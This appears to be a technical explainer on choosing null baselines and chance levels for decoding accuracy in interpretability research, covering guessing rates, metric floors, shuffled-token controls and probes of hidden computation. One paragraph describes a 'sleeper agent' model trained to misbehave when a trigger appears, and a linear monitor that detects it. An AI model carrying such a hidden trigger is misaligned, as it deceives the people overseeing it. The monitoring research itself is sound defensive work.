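# Shuffled-token and other null baselines: setting chance levels for decoding accuracy in interpretability experiments

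## What a decoding accuracy has to be compared with

Interpretability research studies what neural networks learn and how they produce their outputs, often through decoding experiments. Researchers run a network on many inputs, record its internal states, and try to recover a value from those states, such as a word's part of speech or an intermediate result in a language model's calculation. They report decoding accuracy, the share of inputs for which the recovered value is correct.

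A decoding accuracy means little on its own. An accuracy of 80% is striking if the same procedure would score 2% on internal states that held nothing about the value, and nearly worthless if it would score 79%. The accuracy has to be compared with a null baseline, which is the accuracy that remains when the researcher removes one specified source of information and keeps everything else. A single experiment can have several null baselines, some much higher than others. The chance level for a particular claim is the baseline that the accuracy must exceed to support that claim.

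### The parts of a decoding experiment

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it computes a long list of numbers for each token, and these numbers are its activations. Most current language models are transformers, in which the layers share a residual stream, a running total that each layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, set out the sum, which in simplified notation is

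hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

Here hₙ is the residual stream after layer n, h₀ is the vector that represents the input token, a is the contribution of each layer's attention (which moves information between tokens), and m is the contribution of its feed-forward network. Unless later layers cancel h₀, information about the identity of the input token stays in the stream at every depth, regardless of what the layers have learned.

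The target is the true value that the researcher wants to recover, and a decoder is any method that turns activations into a guess at that value. One common decoder, the logit lens, needs no training. A model ends its computation by multiplying its final residual stream by a fixed matrix, which gives each token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an earlier layer to show which tokens score highest there. A probe is a small supervised model, often a single linear layer, that researchers fit to activations labelled with the target and then test on fresh examples. A judge is a language model that receives a list of decoded tokens and names the value they suggest.

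Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, used a logit lens followed by a judge. They asked two large open-weights models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, questions such as the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, with meaningless filler such as rows of dots between the question and the answer. The targets were the two atomic numbers, which the models never wrote down. The researchers applied the logit lens to the residual stream at the filler positions in the second half of the layers. They subtracted each token's average score across examples, summed the remainders over all these layers and positions, and kept the 50 highest-scoring tokens. A judge, either Claude Haiku 4.5 or the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, saw this list without the question and returned ranked guesses.

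Their figures show that decoding accuracy can depend heavily on the decoder. On DeepSeek V3, the two atomic numbers were the top two numeric tokens in the list in 35.2% of examples. Both were among the first two guesses in 51.1% of examples with Haiku as judge and 82.3% with Sonnet. DeepSeek's activations were the same in all three cases. Sonnet did better because it could use other tokens in the list, such as the names of elements, to pick out the right numbers. On a chain of equations with nonsense variable names, which offered no such clues, taking the top numeric tokens directly scored 82.1% and both judges scored 82.6%.

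A decoding accuracy is also comparable with a baseline only if both allow the same number of guesses. When the question contained only one fact to retrieve, Sonnet's first guess was right in 83.7% of examples, one of its first two in 94.3%, and one of its first ten in 99.2%.

### Four other explanations for 80%

Suppose a researcher runs a language model on 1,000 sentences that each name one country, and records the residual stream at the last token of each sentence. She trains a probe on half of the sentences to predict the country's continent, and it is right on 80% of the other half. This accuracy could mean that the model represents the continent, as she would like to conclude, but at least four other explanations also fit it.

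The answers may have been easy to guess. Suppose 60% of her sentences name a European country. A decoder that ignores the activations and always answers "Europe" scores 60%. If another 20% name an Asian country and she counts an answer as correct when either of the first two guesses is right, then always guessing "Europe" first and "Asia" second scores 80% without any model. This guessing rate depends only on the possible answers, their frequencies and the scoring rule.

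Or the decoder may have learned the task itself. The probe was trained on 500 sentences labelled with the correct continent. If Kenya appears in both halves of the data, the activations only have to identify a sentence as being about Kenya, because the probe can learn from its labels that Kenya is in Africa, and the geographical knowledge is then in the probe rather than the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, raised this doubt about probes for grammar. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a probe names a word's grammatical category with 85% accuracy but may only be recognising the word. A judge can have a similar problem without any labels, because it already has general knowledge and its prompt describes what sort of answer to look for.

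The input text may also have revealed the answer. Some of the sentences mention the savannah or the euro, and a program that counts words could identify the continent from those. In that case, the researcher learns nothing from the probe's success that she could not have learned from the sentences. Decoders built from language models are especially prone to this problem, because they can reconstruct the input from the activations and answer from the reconstruction. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found this problem to be severe and widespread in systems that describe activations in words.

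Finally, any network with the same architecture might carry the information, even without training. A transformer with random weights still turns "Kenya" and "Peru" into different vectors, and its attention mixes some of that difference into later positions. A probe trained on those positions could do well even though the network has learned nothing. In a small demonstration in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a sentiment probe reached nontrivial accuracy on a language model with random weights.

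Image researchers ran into the last two problems earlier, with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly drove a network's decision. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe how Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced all of a network's learned parameters with random ones and found that many saliency methods produced nearly the same maps as before. Many of the maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no network. People had found the maps convincing because edges look important to them. Saliency maps have no decoding accuracy, but a decoding result can also look right without depending on anything the network learned.

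*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the baselines that probing studies have used, including always giving the most frequent answer, probing context-independent word vectors, and probing a randomised version of the model. These baselines measure how much each explanation could account for the 80% accuracy in the invented example.

| Explanation of the 80% | Baseline that measures it | What the baseline removes | What it keeps |
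|---|---|---|---|
| The answers were easy to guess | Calculated guessing rate | Text, network and decoder | Possible answers, their frequencies, number of guesses |
| The decoder learned or already knew the task | Shuffled tokens or labels | The link between an example's activations and its target | Network, type of decoder, set of answers |
| The text gave the answer away | Text-only baseline | The activations | Input text and targets |
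| Any network of that shape would do | Untrained network | Everything the network learned in training | Architecture, text, decoder and targets |

How the labels are shuffled matters when the probe may have memorised words. If the researcher assigns continents at random across sentences, Kenya's label changes from one sentence to another. The probe then can't memorise a consistent label for it, so its score falls even if memorising was all it did before. To measure memorisation, the researcher has to give each country one random continent and keep it across all sentences. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task.

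The explanations also overlap. A probe that only recognises country names may do well because of its labels, would do well on the bare text, and could do well on an untrained network, all for the same reason. The researcher therefore cannot subtract each baseline from 80% in turn and treat the remainder as the model's contribution. She has to decide which baselines the probe must beat to support her claim.

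### One link at a time

A control is informative when it removes one relationship and keeps everything else the same. Which relationship to remove depends on the claim being tested. The guessing rate is an exception because it removes nearly everything at once. It is therefore the easiest baseline to beat, and further controls are needed only for scores that exceed it.

Brauer and colleagues' shuffled-token control follows the rule closely. They replaced each example's list of 50 tokens with a list from another example that had the same model, task and kind of filler, and still scored the judge against the original target. This removed only the connection between the list and the target, leaving the judge with the same prompt, the same general knowledge and a list that looked like all the others. Using 50 random words would also have removed every hint of what the task was about, making it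 impossible to tell which change lowered the score.

The same control leaves other links intact, such as the one between the question's text and the answer. Anyone who knows some chemistry can read the question about tungsten and carbon and name 74 and 6 without looking at the model's activations, so a text-only baseline on that task could be very high. A high baseline would not undermine the claim that the filler positions carry the two numbers, but it would refute a claim that an auditor needs the activations to find out what the numbers are.

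### Three claims and what each has to beat

The weakest claim is that the value can be decoded, and comparing the accuracy with the guessing rate and a shuffle is enough to test it. The claim is weak because activations derive from the input and may preserve most of it. As *Excess Separability* (2026) notes in summarising earlier work, a sufficiently expressive probe can recover any property that is computable from the input, so a high accuracy may reflect the power of the probe. A low accuracy is poor evidence that the value is absent. A linear probe may fail because the value is present in a form it cannot read, or at another layer or token.

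The weak claim is enough for some purposes. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in its input. A simple linear detector on the residual stream separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered input scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. Such a monitor has to raise an alarm at the right moment, and it can do so whether or not the model acts on the signal the detector reads.

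**The model's processing made the value easy to decode.** On this claim, the network turned a sentence about Kenya into a state from which "Africa" is easier to decode than it was from the words. Beating a shuffled baseline cannot support this, because a network that only copied its input forward would beat it too. The researcher has to compare the accuracy with what an equally powerful decoder achieves on the text, on the word vectors at the bottom of the network, or on an untrained network. A strong enough decoder could work out the continent from the words alone, and the difference the researcher wants to measure would disappear. That difference can show up with a weak decoder, which is a reason besides convenience for the usual preference for linear probes.

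*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several altered networks that could serve as the comparison, including ones with all weights randomised, ones with only one block reset, and partly trained checkpoints. Resetting every weight tests whether training mattered at all, while resetting one block tests whether training that block mattered. If a probe decodes the continent more accurately from layer 20 than from a fully random network, that doesn't show that layer 20 computes the continent, since layer 5 may already have computed it.

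No null baseline for decoding accuracy, however low, can establish that the model uses the decoded value. A network can carry information that none of its later layers use, such as something left over from an earlier step. *Beyond Decodability* reports results from probes on wav2vec2, a model of spoken language. At the best layer for each task, a probe identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) and the speech sound with 70.3%. The higher score for speaker identity shows only that the information is available, not that it shapes the model's representations more than speech sounds do.

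Showing that a model uses the information decoded from its activations requires changing those activations and observing the output. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) cites experiments by Elazar and colleagues (2021), who removed information about features such as part of speech from a model's activations and measured how its performance on its main task changed. Removing information that could be decoded with high accuracy did not always have a large effect on performance.

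## Calculating the guessing rate from the answers alone

A researcher can calculate the guessing rate before running a model. In the invented experiment on countries and continents, 60% of the sentences named a European country, 20% an Asian one, 10% an African one, 5% a South American one, 4% a North American one and 1% an Oceanian one. This gives k = 6 possible answers, each with its own frequency p.

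| How the guesser answers | Guessing rate | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Picks evenly among the k answers | 1/k | 16.7% |
| Picks each answer as often as it occurs | sum of all p² | 41.4% |
| Always names the commonest answer | largest p | 60% |
| Makes K different guesses, commonest first | sum of the K largest p | 80% for K = 2, 90% for K = 3 |

Guessing uniformly among k answers gives an expected accuracy of 1/k whatever their frequencies, because each target has the same chance of a match. With six answers, that is 16.7%. A guesser who follows the frequencies says "Europe" 60% of the time and is right 60% of those times, which contributes 0.36 to the expected accuracy, and the other five answers add about 0.05. With one guess per target, any strategy that ignores the activations has an expected accuracy equal to a weighted average of the answer frequencies, so it can't exceed 60%,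 the frequency of the most common answer. The probe's 80% should therefore be compared with 60%, since comparing it with 16.7% makes the probe look much better than it is.

A probe that has learned nothing useful does not always score as well as guessing the most common answer every time. *Probing with Noise* (2022) uses two random baselines: random predictions on the test set, and a probe trained on randomly generated vectors, which can learn only how often each class occurs. A heavily constrained probe will usually predict the most common class. A probe that memorises its training vectors behaves more like the second row of the table, because a new random vector resembles an arbitrary training example and gets that example's label. In the invented experiment, such a probe would score about 41%, while always guessing the most common class would score 60%.

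Allowing several guesses raises the guessing rate, and requiring several correct values lowers it. If atomic numbers were spread evenly over 100 elements, ten guesses would include a single target 10% of the time, while two guesses would match both members of a pair of different numbers once in 4,950 attempts. Brauer and colleagues' scores for ten guesses at one fact and for two guesses at a pair therefore have very different chance levels. Both levels would be higher if the questions favoured familiar elements.

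### Floors for metrics other than accuracy

Other metrics for scoring a decoder have different chance levels from accuracy. For example, a detector might classify sentences by whether they are about Africa, when one in ten is.

| Metric | Best strategy without activations | Floor | With 10% positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Always name the commonest class | largest p | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | Any | 1/k | 50% |
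| AUROC | Any | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average precision | Rank the examples at random | share of positives | about 0.10 |
| F1 | Always answer "yes" | 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of positives | 0.18 |

Under balanced accuracy, a detector that always answers "no" scores 50%, because it gets every negative example right and every positive example wrong. With k classes, a guesser that ignores the activations gives any particular answer at the same rate in every class, so its class accuracies add up to one and average 1/k. Its AUROC is 0.5 because the scores for positive and negative examples come from the same distribution, so either is equally likely to be higher.

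Average precision is calculated from a ranking of the examples by score. For each positive example, we take the share of positives among the examples ranked at or above it, then average those shares. A random ranking gives an average precision close to the overall share of positives, so 0.5 is well above chance when positives are rare but about chance level when half the examples are positive.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of positives found). Always answering "yes" gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of positives. The floor is 0.18 here, but it rises to 0.67 when the classes are equally common. Macro-averaged F1, the mean of the F1 scores for all the classes, is an exception in that the best blind strategy is to guess each class at random in proportion to its frequency. On a large test set with k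 classes, this gives 1/k, or 0.167 for the six continents, against 0.125 for always answering "Europe". For numerical targets, the usual metric is R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain. Always predicting the mean gives an R² of zero.

The choice of metric matters most when a few labels dominate. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, labelled tokens in Python functions by the number of brackets open at that point. In 2,000 chunks of code, only 7 of the 16 possible labels occurred, and most tokens had few brackets open. Overall and balanced accuracy differed by up to 55 percentage points. Probes already reached 86% and 82% accuracy at the input layers of two small pretrained models, which Jiang attributes to the skewed labels.

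### Scoring rules that accept more than one answer

The formulas above assume that each answer matches exactly one target. If the scoring rule lets an answer match several, the researcher has to add up the frequencies of all the targets each possible answer would match, then take the largest total. For example, if "Congo" counts for both the Republic of the Congo and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a guesser who always writes "Congo" is right as often as the two targets appear combined. Aliases also help a decoder that produces words more or less at random, because each extra accepted spelling gives it another way to match.

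Substring matching can accept wrong answers by accident. Ignoring capital letters, "Somalia" contains "Mali" and "Romania" contains "Oman". The problem is worse with numbers. If the target is 6, the atomic number of carbon, and a scoring program looks for that digit anywhere in the answer, 19 of the numbers from 1 to 100 will pass instead of one. Longer answers raise the guessing rate further. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) followed earlier work in letting a language model write up to 20 tokens about an activation and counting the output as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in it. Under that rule, an output that listed all six continents would be counted as correct whenever the answer was a continent.

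For numerical targets, researchers sometimes accept near misses. If the targets are spread evenly over the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and any answer within m of the target counts as correct, always giving the same answer is right up to (2m + 1)% of the time, or 5% for m = 2. Real targets tend to cluster, which can raise this rate. If 30% of them lie between 6 and 10, always answering 8 scores 30% for m = 2.

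The largest increase comes from counting a hit when any of several outputs is right. If each of L outputs has an independent chance g of matching the target, at least one matches with probability

1 − (1 − g)ᴸ

If each output has a g = 2% chance of containing the answer by luck, and the outputs are independent, the chance that at least one of L = 32 outputs contains it is 1 − (1 − g)^L, or about 48%. In Patchscopes, a method for putting activations into words, the researcher inserts an activation from the model under study into a language model that is completing a prompt such as "The name of the city is". According to Li and colleagues, the usual procedure is to repeat this at every layer of the second model, with one output per layer, and count the example as correct if any output contains the answer. On naming an athlete's sport, Llama 3.1 8B scored 73% under this rule and 22% with a single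 insertion layer, although the two figures also differ in the layers that supplied the activations.

The formula is only a rough guide, because outputs from neighbouring layers tend to repeat each other. If all 32 outputs were identical, the rate would stay at 2%, and if no two could be right on the same example, it would reach 64%. The rate is also lower when some targets are easier to guess than others. When half the targets have a 4% chance per output and the other half have none, the average chance is still 2%, but the any-output rate is about 36% instead of 48%. A researcher who has blind guesses can avoid these assumptions by running the guesses through the same scoring program.

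Choosing the best layer also raises the guessing rate, but by less if one layer is chosen for many examples at once. *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs* tested whether models could raise or lower the activation of a concept, such as bread, while copying out an unrelated sentence. One of its monitors, the Jacobian lens, reads vocabulary tokens from activations, and the researchers counted a hit when the concept was among the top ten tokens at the layer that responded most to that concept. With 50 trials and a 2% chance of a hit at each of 16 independent layers, the best single layer would average about 6% by luck, whereas accepting a hit at any layer would give 28%. For their trained probes, the researchers fixed the guessing rate directly by setting each probe's threshold so that it fired on 1% of trials in which the model had received no instruction about the concept.

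### When the decoder may be right or exactly wrong

Some decoders sort examples into two groups without saying which group is which. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a probe that separates true statements from false ones without labels. The model reads each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and the probe gives each version a probability of being true. Training pushes the two probabilities to add up to one and not both be near 0.5. A probe that gets every question wrong meets these conditions just as well as one that gets every question right.

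To score a test set, Burns and colleagues therefore tried both ways of naming the groups and kept the higher accuracy. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) used the same rule, and *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) called this step truth-disambiguation. If a is the accuracy under one naming, the reported figure is the larger of a and 1 − a, so it cannot fall below 50%.

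For n coin-flip guesses, the reported figure averages about 0.5 + 0.4/√n. That is 54% for 100 items and 52% for 400, the size of most of Burns and colleagues' test sets. The correction would be minor if errors were independent, but structure in the activations can make errors correlated. For example, the activations for film reviews may form two clusters, positive and negative, and a random direction will often separate them fairly well. If half of all random directions scored 80% and the other half 20%, the average would be 50% under a fixed naming and 80% under the sign-free rule.

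Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, measured the size of the effect by scoring untrained, randomly initialized CCS probes. They averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets. He pointed out that swapping the predictions whenever accuracy is below 50% extracts one bit of information from the test labels. He advised researchers to compare CCS with random probes rather than with 50%.

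The 75% does not carry over to other datasets. Roger used only two models, and only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90%, so the distinction between true and false was already easy to decode. The prompt also matters. Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS and two other unsupervised methods then fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews' sentiment. The two other methods and many of the CCS runs accurately sorted the prompts by the added word instead. Researchers who use a random-probe floor therefore have to measure it again for each dataset and prompt.

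CCS must beat the untrained probe's 75% to support the claim that training found a particularly good direction. That figure isn't strictly a guessing rate, because an untrained probe still uses the activations. Choosing the probe's sign on separate labelled examples would bring pure noise back to 50%, but a random probe on well-separated clusters would keep most of its accuracy.

### Guessing rates that depend on position

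A decoder often has access to information that narrows down the answers without revealing the target, such as a token's position in the sequence. The researcher then has to find how often the most common answer occurs at each position and average those rates. The average is at least as high as the rate for the most common answer overall.

Jiang trained small networks on three tasks in which the target changes with every token. In the parity task, the target is whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In the Dyck task, the target is the number of brackets currently open, from 0 to 10. In the S₃ task, each token stands for one of two ways of rearranging three objects, and the target is the combined effect of the rearrangements so far, which has six possible values.

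| Task | Possible answers | 1/k | Rate given the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 2 | .5000 | .5000 |
| Dyck | 11 | .0909 | .2423 |
| S₃ | 6 | .1667 | .1771 |

Knowing the position doesn't help in guessing parity, where both answers stay equally likely, but it helps a great deal with bracket depth. The first bracket has to be an opening one, so the depth there is always 1. After that, the depth is odd at odd positions and even at even ones, which rules out about half the values at each position. In the S₃ task, only two of the six results are possible after the first token, but this advantage soon fades. Jiang also trained probes on label sequences that belonged to other inputs, and the probes' average scores stayed within about a quarter of a percentage point of the calculated rates.

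The same calculation applies to prompt templates. Suppose half the country sentences use a template in which 90% of the answers are "Europe", and half use one in which 40% are "Asia" and 30% are "Europe". Europe still makes up 60% of the answers overall, but a decoder that can distinguish the templates can reach 65% accuracy by guessing each template's most common answer.

### Chance-corrected scores

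To compare results with different floors, researchers often rescale accuracy so that the floor becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

(a − c)/(1 − c)

Here a is the accuracy and c is the chance level. The continent probe's 80% accuracy becomes 0.50 if c is the frequency of the most common answer and 0.76 if c is 1/k, so the corrected score is only as reliable as the choice of c. Jiang corrected the Dyck results with c = 1/11 rather than the position-dependent .2423. With c = 1/11, a probe given only the position would score 0.17 instead of 0. Using the higher chance level lowers one LSTM's first-layer score from 0.73 to 0.68 but hardly changes scores near 1.

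Cohen's kappa uses the same formula, but its c also depends on how often the decoder gives each answer. To calculate c, the researcher multiplies each answer's frequency among the targets by its frequency among the guesses, then adds up the products. A decoder that always guesses "Europe" gets c = 0.60 and a kappa of 0. A decoder that is right 55% of the time and guesses each continent as often as it occurs gets c = 0.414 and a kappa of 0.23, but it scores −0.125 against the most-common-answer floor. Its guesses depend on the targets, which supports a claim that the information is present, but guessing "Europe" every time would be more accurate. Kappa is also hard to compare across datasets with different answer frequencies. When 95% of both targets and guesses are positive, an accuracy of 95% gives a kappa of only 0.47.

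The corrected score can also be read as the share of the baseline's errors that the decoder avoids. Roger wrote of his results that CCS beat random probes, but not by a huge margin. Burns replied that going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the errors to a fifth. The corrected score for 95% accuracy is 0.80 with the random-probe baseline of 75%, and 0.90 with a baseline of 50%. Burns has a fair point about the size of the improvement, since 20 percentage points is a large gain when only 25 are available, but this does not justify using 50% as the baseline.

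Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, applied the same idea to numerical targets. They trained probes to predict the coordinates and populations of cities and countries from language models' representations of the names, and trained control probes on randomly permuted targets. Their probe error reduction is

1 − (error on the real task)/(error on the control task)

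When the error is 1 minus the accuracy, this equals (a − c)/(1 − c). With other error measures, the score can be high because the control did badly. In one comparison of six models, a linear probe that predicted country populations from GPT-2 had the largest error but also the best error reduction, 0.37, because its control probe had done so badly. Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, scored −0.24 in the same comparison, which means its probe did worse on the real populations than on scrambled ones.

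A control probe can do worse than guessing because it fits noise in its training data. If always predicting the mean gives an error of 100, the control probe 150 and the real probe 110, then the real probe's error reduction relative to the control is 0.27, even though it does worse than predicting the mean. Using the lower of the two baseline errors prevents this.

All of these scores treat 1 as the maximum, but 1 may not be attainable. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, replaces it with a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows, and reports (score − floor)/(ceiling − floor). He trained small transformers to pool the results of simulated studies and probed them for a quantity that the inputs determined only partly. When he moved to noisier data, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, so the share of the available range that the probe recovered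 rose from 0.78 to 0.82. Fixing the ceiling at 1 would have made the representation look worse, because the corrected score would have dropped from 0.64 to 0.34.

Garg's floor can include simple facts about the input as well as answer frequencies. For a network trained on the board game Othello, a linear probe predicted the state of each square with 74% accuracy. Its corrected score is 0.52 against a chance level of 46%. A predictor that used only which player had placed each disc, without accounting for later captures that flip discs, reached 80% accuracy. The probe's corrected score against that floor is −0.30.

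Dividing by a small range makes the normalized score unstable. With a floor of 0.97 and a ceiling of 1, a change of one percentage point in the raw score moves the normalized score by about a third. Estimating the ceiling too low inflates the normalized score. A floor well below chance widens the range, and in that case Garg reports the raw score instead.

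## Shuffled-token controls for decoders that interpret a list of tokens

The formulas for guessing rates work when the researcher knows how a decoder would guess without the activations. She doesn't know this if the decoder ends in a judge, which may favour certain numbers or be more likely to guess uranium than ytterbium. She has to measure how often the judge is right when the token list contains no information about the example. The shuffled-token control does this by giving the judge lists from other examples, called donors. Brauer and colleagues used it in their study of filler tokens, and their results also show its limitations.

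### The filler-token study

Early tests found that adding filler before the answer did not help commercial language models, but recent models do benefit. Greenblatt found that 300 tokens of counting filler (1, 2, 3 and so on) raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-step questions from 18% to 34%. Brauer and colleagues built on this work by testing for the same effect in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 with four kinds of question. The models saw five solved examples and then had to answer immediately, without written reasoning.

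| Task | Example | Hidden value | DeepSeek V3's accuracy, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | Age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 35 | 54%, 72% |
| Two-fact addition | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 74 and 6 | 21%, 24% |
| Letter position | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | Chandigarh | 61%, 70% |
| System of equations | bec = 50, cad = 2bec − 21; what is 2cad − 29? | 79 | 31%, 61% |

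Some letter questions asked about a chemical element, identified by its atomic number, instead of a capital. Unlike the other tasks, the equations don't require the model to recall a fact, and it computes every hidden value from numbers in the prompt.

Decoding accuracy cannot show whether the models use what the filler positions hold, so the researchers also tested this directly. A transformer stores keys and values for each token, which later tokens read through attention. The researchers copied the stored entries for the filler tokens of one question into the model's run on another question that had the same number to add but a different fact. With 100 dots, the first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the candidates for the next token, and the model gave that answer in 13% of runs. On two-fact addition with 50 dots, copying only the 12 positions where the logit lens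 most often showed the first atomic number produced 93% of the effect of copying all 53.

The decoding pipeline turns the same positions into the list of 50 tokens given to the judge. At each layer and position, it keeps only the 30 highest-scoring tokens from a vocabulary of about 129,000, then adds up the scores. Subtracting each token's average across examples removes formatting words that score high everywhere. On two-fact addition with ten dots, this subtraction raised Sonnet's two-guess accuracy from 73.8% to 82.4%. With counting filler, it lowered Haiku's ten-guess accuracy from 90.6% to 79.1%, because the numerals in the filler can also be the atomic numbers that the judge needs.

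One list the researchers print begins with the Chinese word for boron, followed by "Neptune", "filler", "93", a Chinese phrase meaning "number five", "5", "Np", "Californ", "uranium" and a full stop. Anyone who knows some chemistry would answer 5 and 93, the atomic numbers of boron and neptunium. A judge would get the same score whether it copied those numbers from the list or worked them out from the names.

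### What the judge already knows

Brauer and colleagues withheld the question from the judge but still gave it a lot of context. They told it in the prompt that the tokens were hints about specific numbers a model was thinking about during a calculation, that words such as "Filler" were irrelevant, and that some tokens might be Chinese. They asked for the numbers and up to ten ranked alternatives, and allowed "null" when the judge couldn't tell. For the letter questions, they also tried prompts that named the type of answer, such as "What city was the model thinking about?"

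Other pipelines give the judge similar help. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) gives a small language model the top tokens from a logit lens, tells it that the model under study has a secret word, and allows it one guess.

Li and colleagues invented people, gave each one a country, a favourite food and other attributes, and trained only the model that reads the activations on these facts, not the model that produces them. The activations could therefore carry a person's name but none of the attributes. The reading model still named the right attribute 24% to 50% of the time with Patchscopes and 12% to 45% of the time with LIT, a method that trains the reader to answer questions about activations. Li and colleagues argue that a faithful reader would have scored zero, which is a little too strict because each attribute had at most ten possible values, so lucky guesses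 account for some of the score. The same problem arises with a judge that is given a list containing "tungsten" and answers 74, since the number may come from chemistry the judge learned in training.

### How to run the control

1. Run the pipeline once and save each example's final list, including the token scores.
2. Group the examples by model, task and filler condition.
3. Within each group, assign every example a donor by a derangement, which is a permutation that leaves no item in its original place.
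4. Give the judge the donor's list, with the same prompt and settings as before.
5. Score the answer against the original example's target, with the same scoring rule and number of guesses.
6. Repeat with several derangements, and report the average and the spread.

Saving the lists first ensures that the control changes only the pairing. If the researcher shuffled the activations separately at each layer, the pipeline would combine several examples, and the judge would see a jumble unlike any real list. A low score could then be due only to the confusing input.

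A derangement, which leaves no item in place, is safer than an ordinary random permutation, which leaves one item in place on average, regardless of the number of items, and at least one in place about 63% of the time. *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?* (2026), a study of protein language models, describes an easy way to produce one: put the examples in random order, then shift the lists by one or more places so that no list stays with its own example. In a group of 236 examples with real accuracy near 100%, one example that kept its own list would add 0.4 percentage points to the shuffled score. That is negligible compared with a real accuracy of 86%, but several of Brauer and colleagues' shuffled rates are no larger than 0.4%.

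The judge's prompt in their study contained nothing specific to an example except its list. Apart from random variation between runs, the judge's answer to a given list should therefore be the same whether the researcher scores it against the donor's target or another example's. She can skip step 4 and rescore the saved answers against other examples' targets. With 350 examples there are 350 × 349 = 122,150 mismatched pairs, and the hit rate over all of them is the exact average over every possible derangement. A single derangement gives a much coarser figure, since each hit changes the rate by 0.3 percentage points. The shortcut fails if the prompt includes the question, because the judge might then combine the right question with the wrong list.

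If she reruns the judge, she should also score its answers against the donors' targets. Accuracy should be about the same as with the unshuffled lists, because the judge is reading the donors' own lists. If it is much lower, something besides the pairing has changed, such as a bug that cut the lists short, and the low shuffled score is meaningless. *Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning* (2026), a study of models that complete computer-aided design programs, similarly required in advance that its control model, trained on deliberately mismatched descriptions, reach a minimum performance before the comparison counted.

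### How narrow the donor pool should be

Drawing donor lists from a very wide pool makes the control too easy to beat. If an element question received a list from a capital question, the judge would see place names and probably fail, but this would show only that lists from the two tasks differ. Drawing donor lists from another filler condition causes a subtler problem, because counting filler changes which numerals appear in the list.

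Donors should also come from questions with the same outcome. Brauer and colleagues scored the decoder mainly on questions that the model had answered correctly, and a donor list from a wrongly answered question would differ from the original in more than its facts. With ten dots, the sum of the two atomic numbers was among DeepSeek V3's top two numeric tokens in 21.7% of correctly answered questions and 2.0% of the others. The two atomic numbers took both top places in 34.0% of correctly answered questions and 55.4% of the others, because the sum rarely took one of those places in the latter.

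Their pool for one-fact addition was still fairly wide. The facts came from a collection of 125 ages at death, 118 atomic numbers and 76 miscellaneous facts, such as counts of vertebrae. If the test questions kept roughly those proportions, only about a third of donors would involve the same kind of fact as the original. The shuffled score would then be low partly because a list about a composer differs from a list about a metal. To test whether the list identifies one person's age among other people's ages, the researcher would have to draw donors for age questions only from other age questions. I would expect the shuffled score to rise, because ages at death cluster, so a donor's age would match more often.

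A narrower pool gives a more demanding baseline because donors share more with the original. *Cross-Subject Modeling for Widefield Calcium Imaging via Atlas-Aligned Spatiotemporal Tokenization* (2026), which decodes animal behaviour from brain recordings, shuffled behaviour only within each recording session. It calls the resulting chance level conservative because the shuffled trials can still share the timing and structure of the task.

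A pool can also become so narrow that some examples have no donor. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) translated activations from one small language model and inserted them into another. As a control, they swapped the translated activations between prompts of equal length. Thirteen of the 396 prompts had a unique length and kept their own activations, so Zhang and Xin based their conclusions on a stricter version of the control that dropped those 13. The choice made little difference, because the inserted activations ruined the answers either way. In a decoding experiment with 90% real accuracy, 13 self-paired examples out of 396 would add about 3 percentage points to the baseline.

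### Whether to exclude donors with the same target

A derangement stops an example from receiving its own list, but the list may still come from an example with the same target. In the invented experiment on continents, 60% of the sentences named a European country, so most European examples would receive a list from another European example. A judge that read every list perfectly would score about 41.4% under shuffling, the same as guessing each continent at random in proportion to how often it occurs.

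If the researcher excluded donors with the same target, that perfect judge would score zero. The exclusion makes the list informative again, because the list now always points to a wrong answer. With only two possible answers, anyone who knew about the exclusion could be right every time by choosing the answer the list didn't suggest. Donors with the same target should therefore stay in the pool when the aim is to measure a chance level. Excluding them is useful for testing whether the judge ever reaches the target from evidence for something else.

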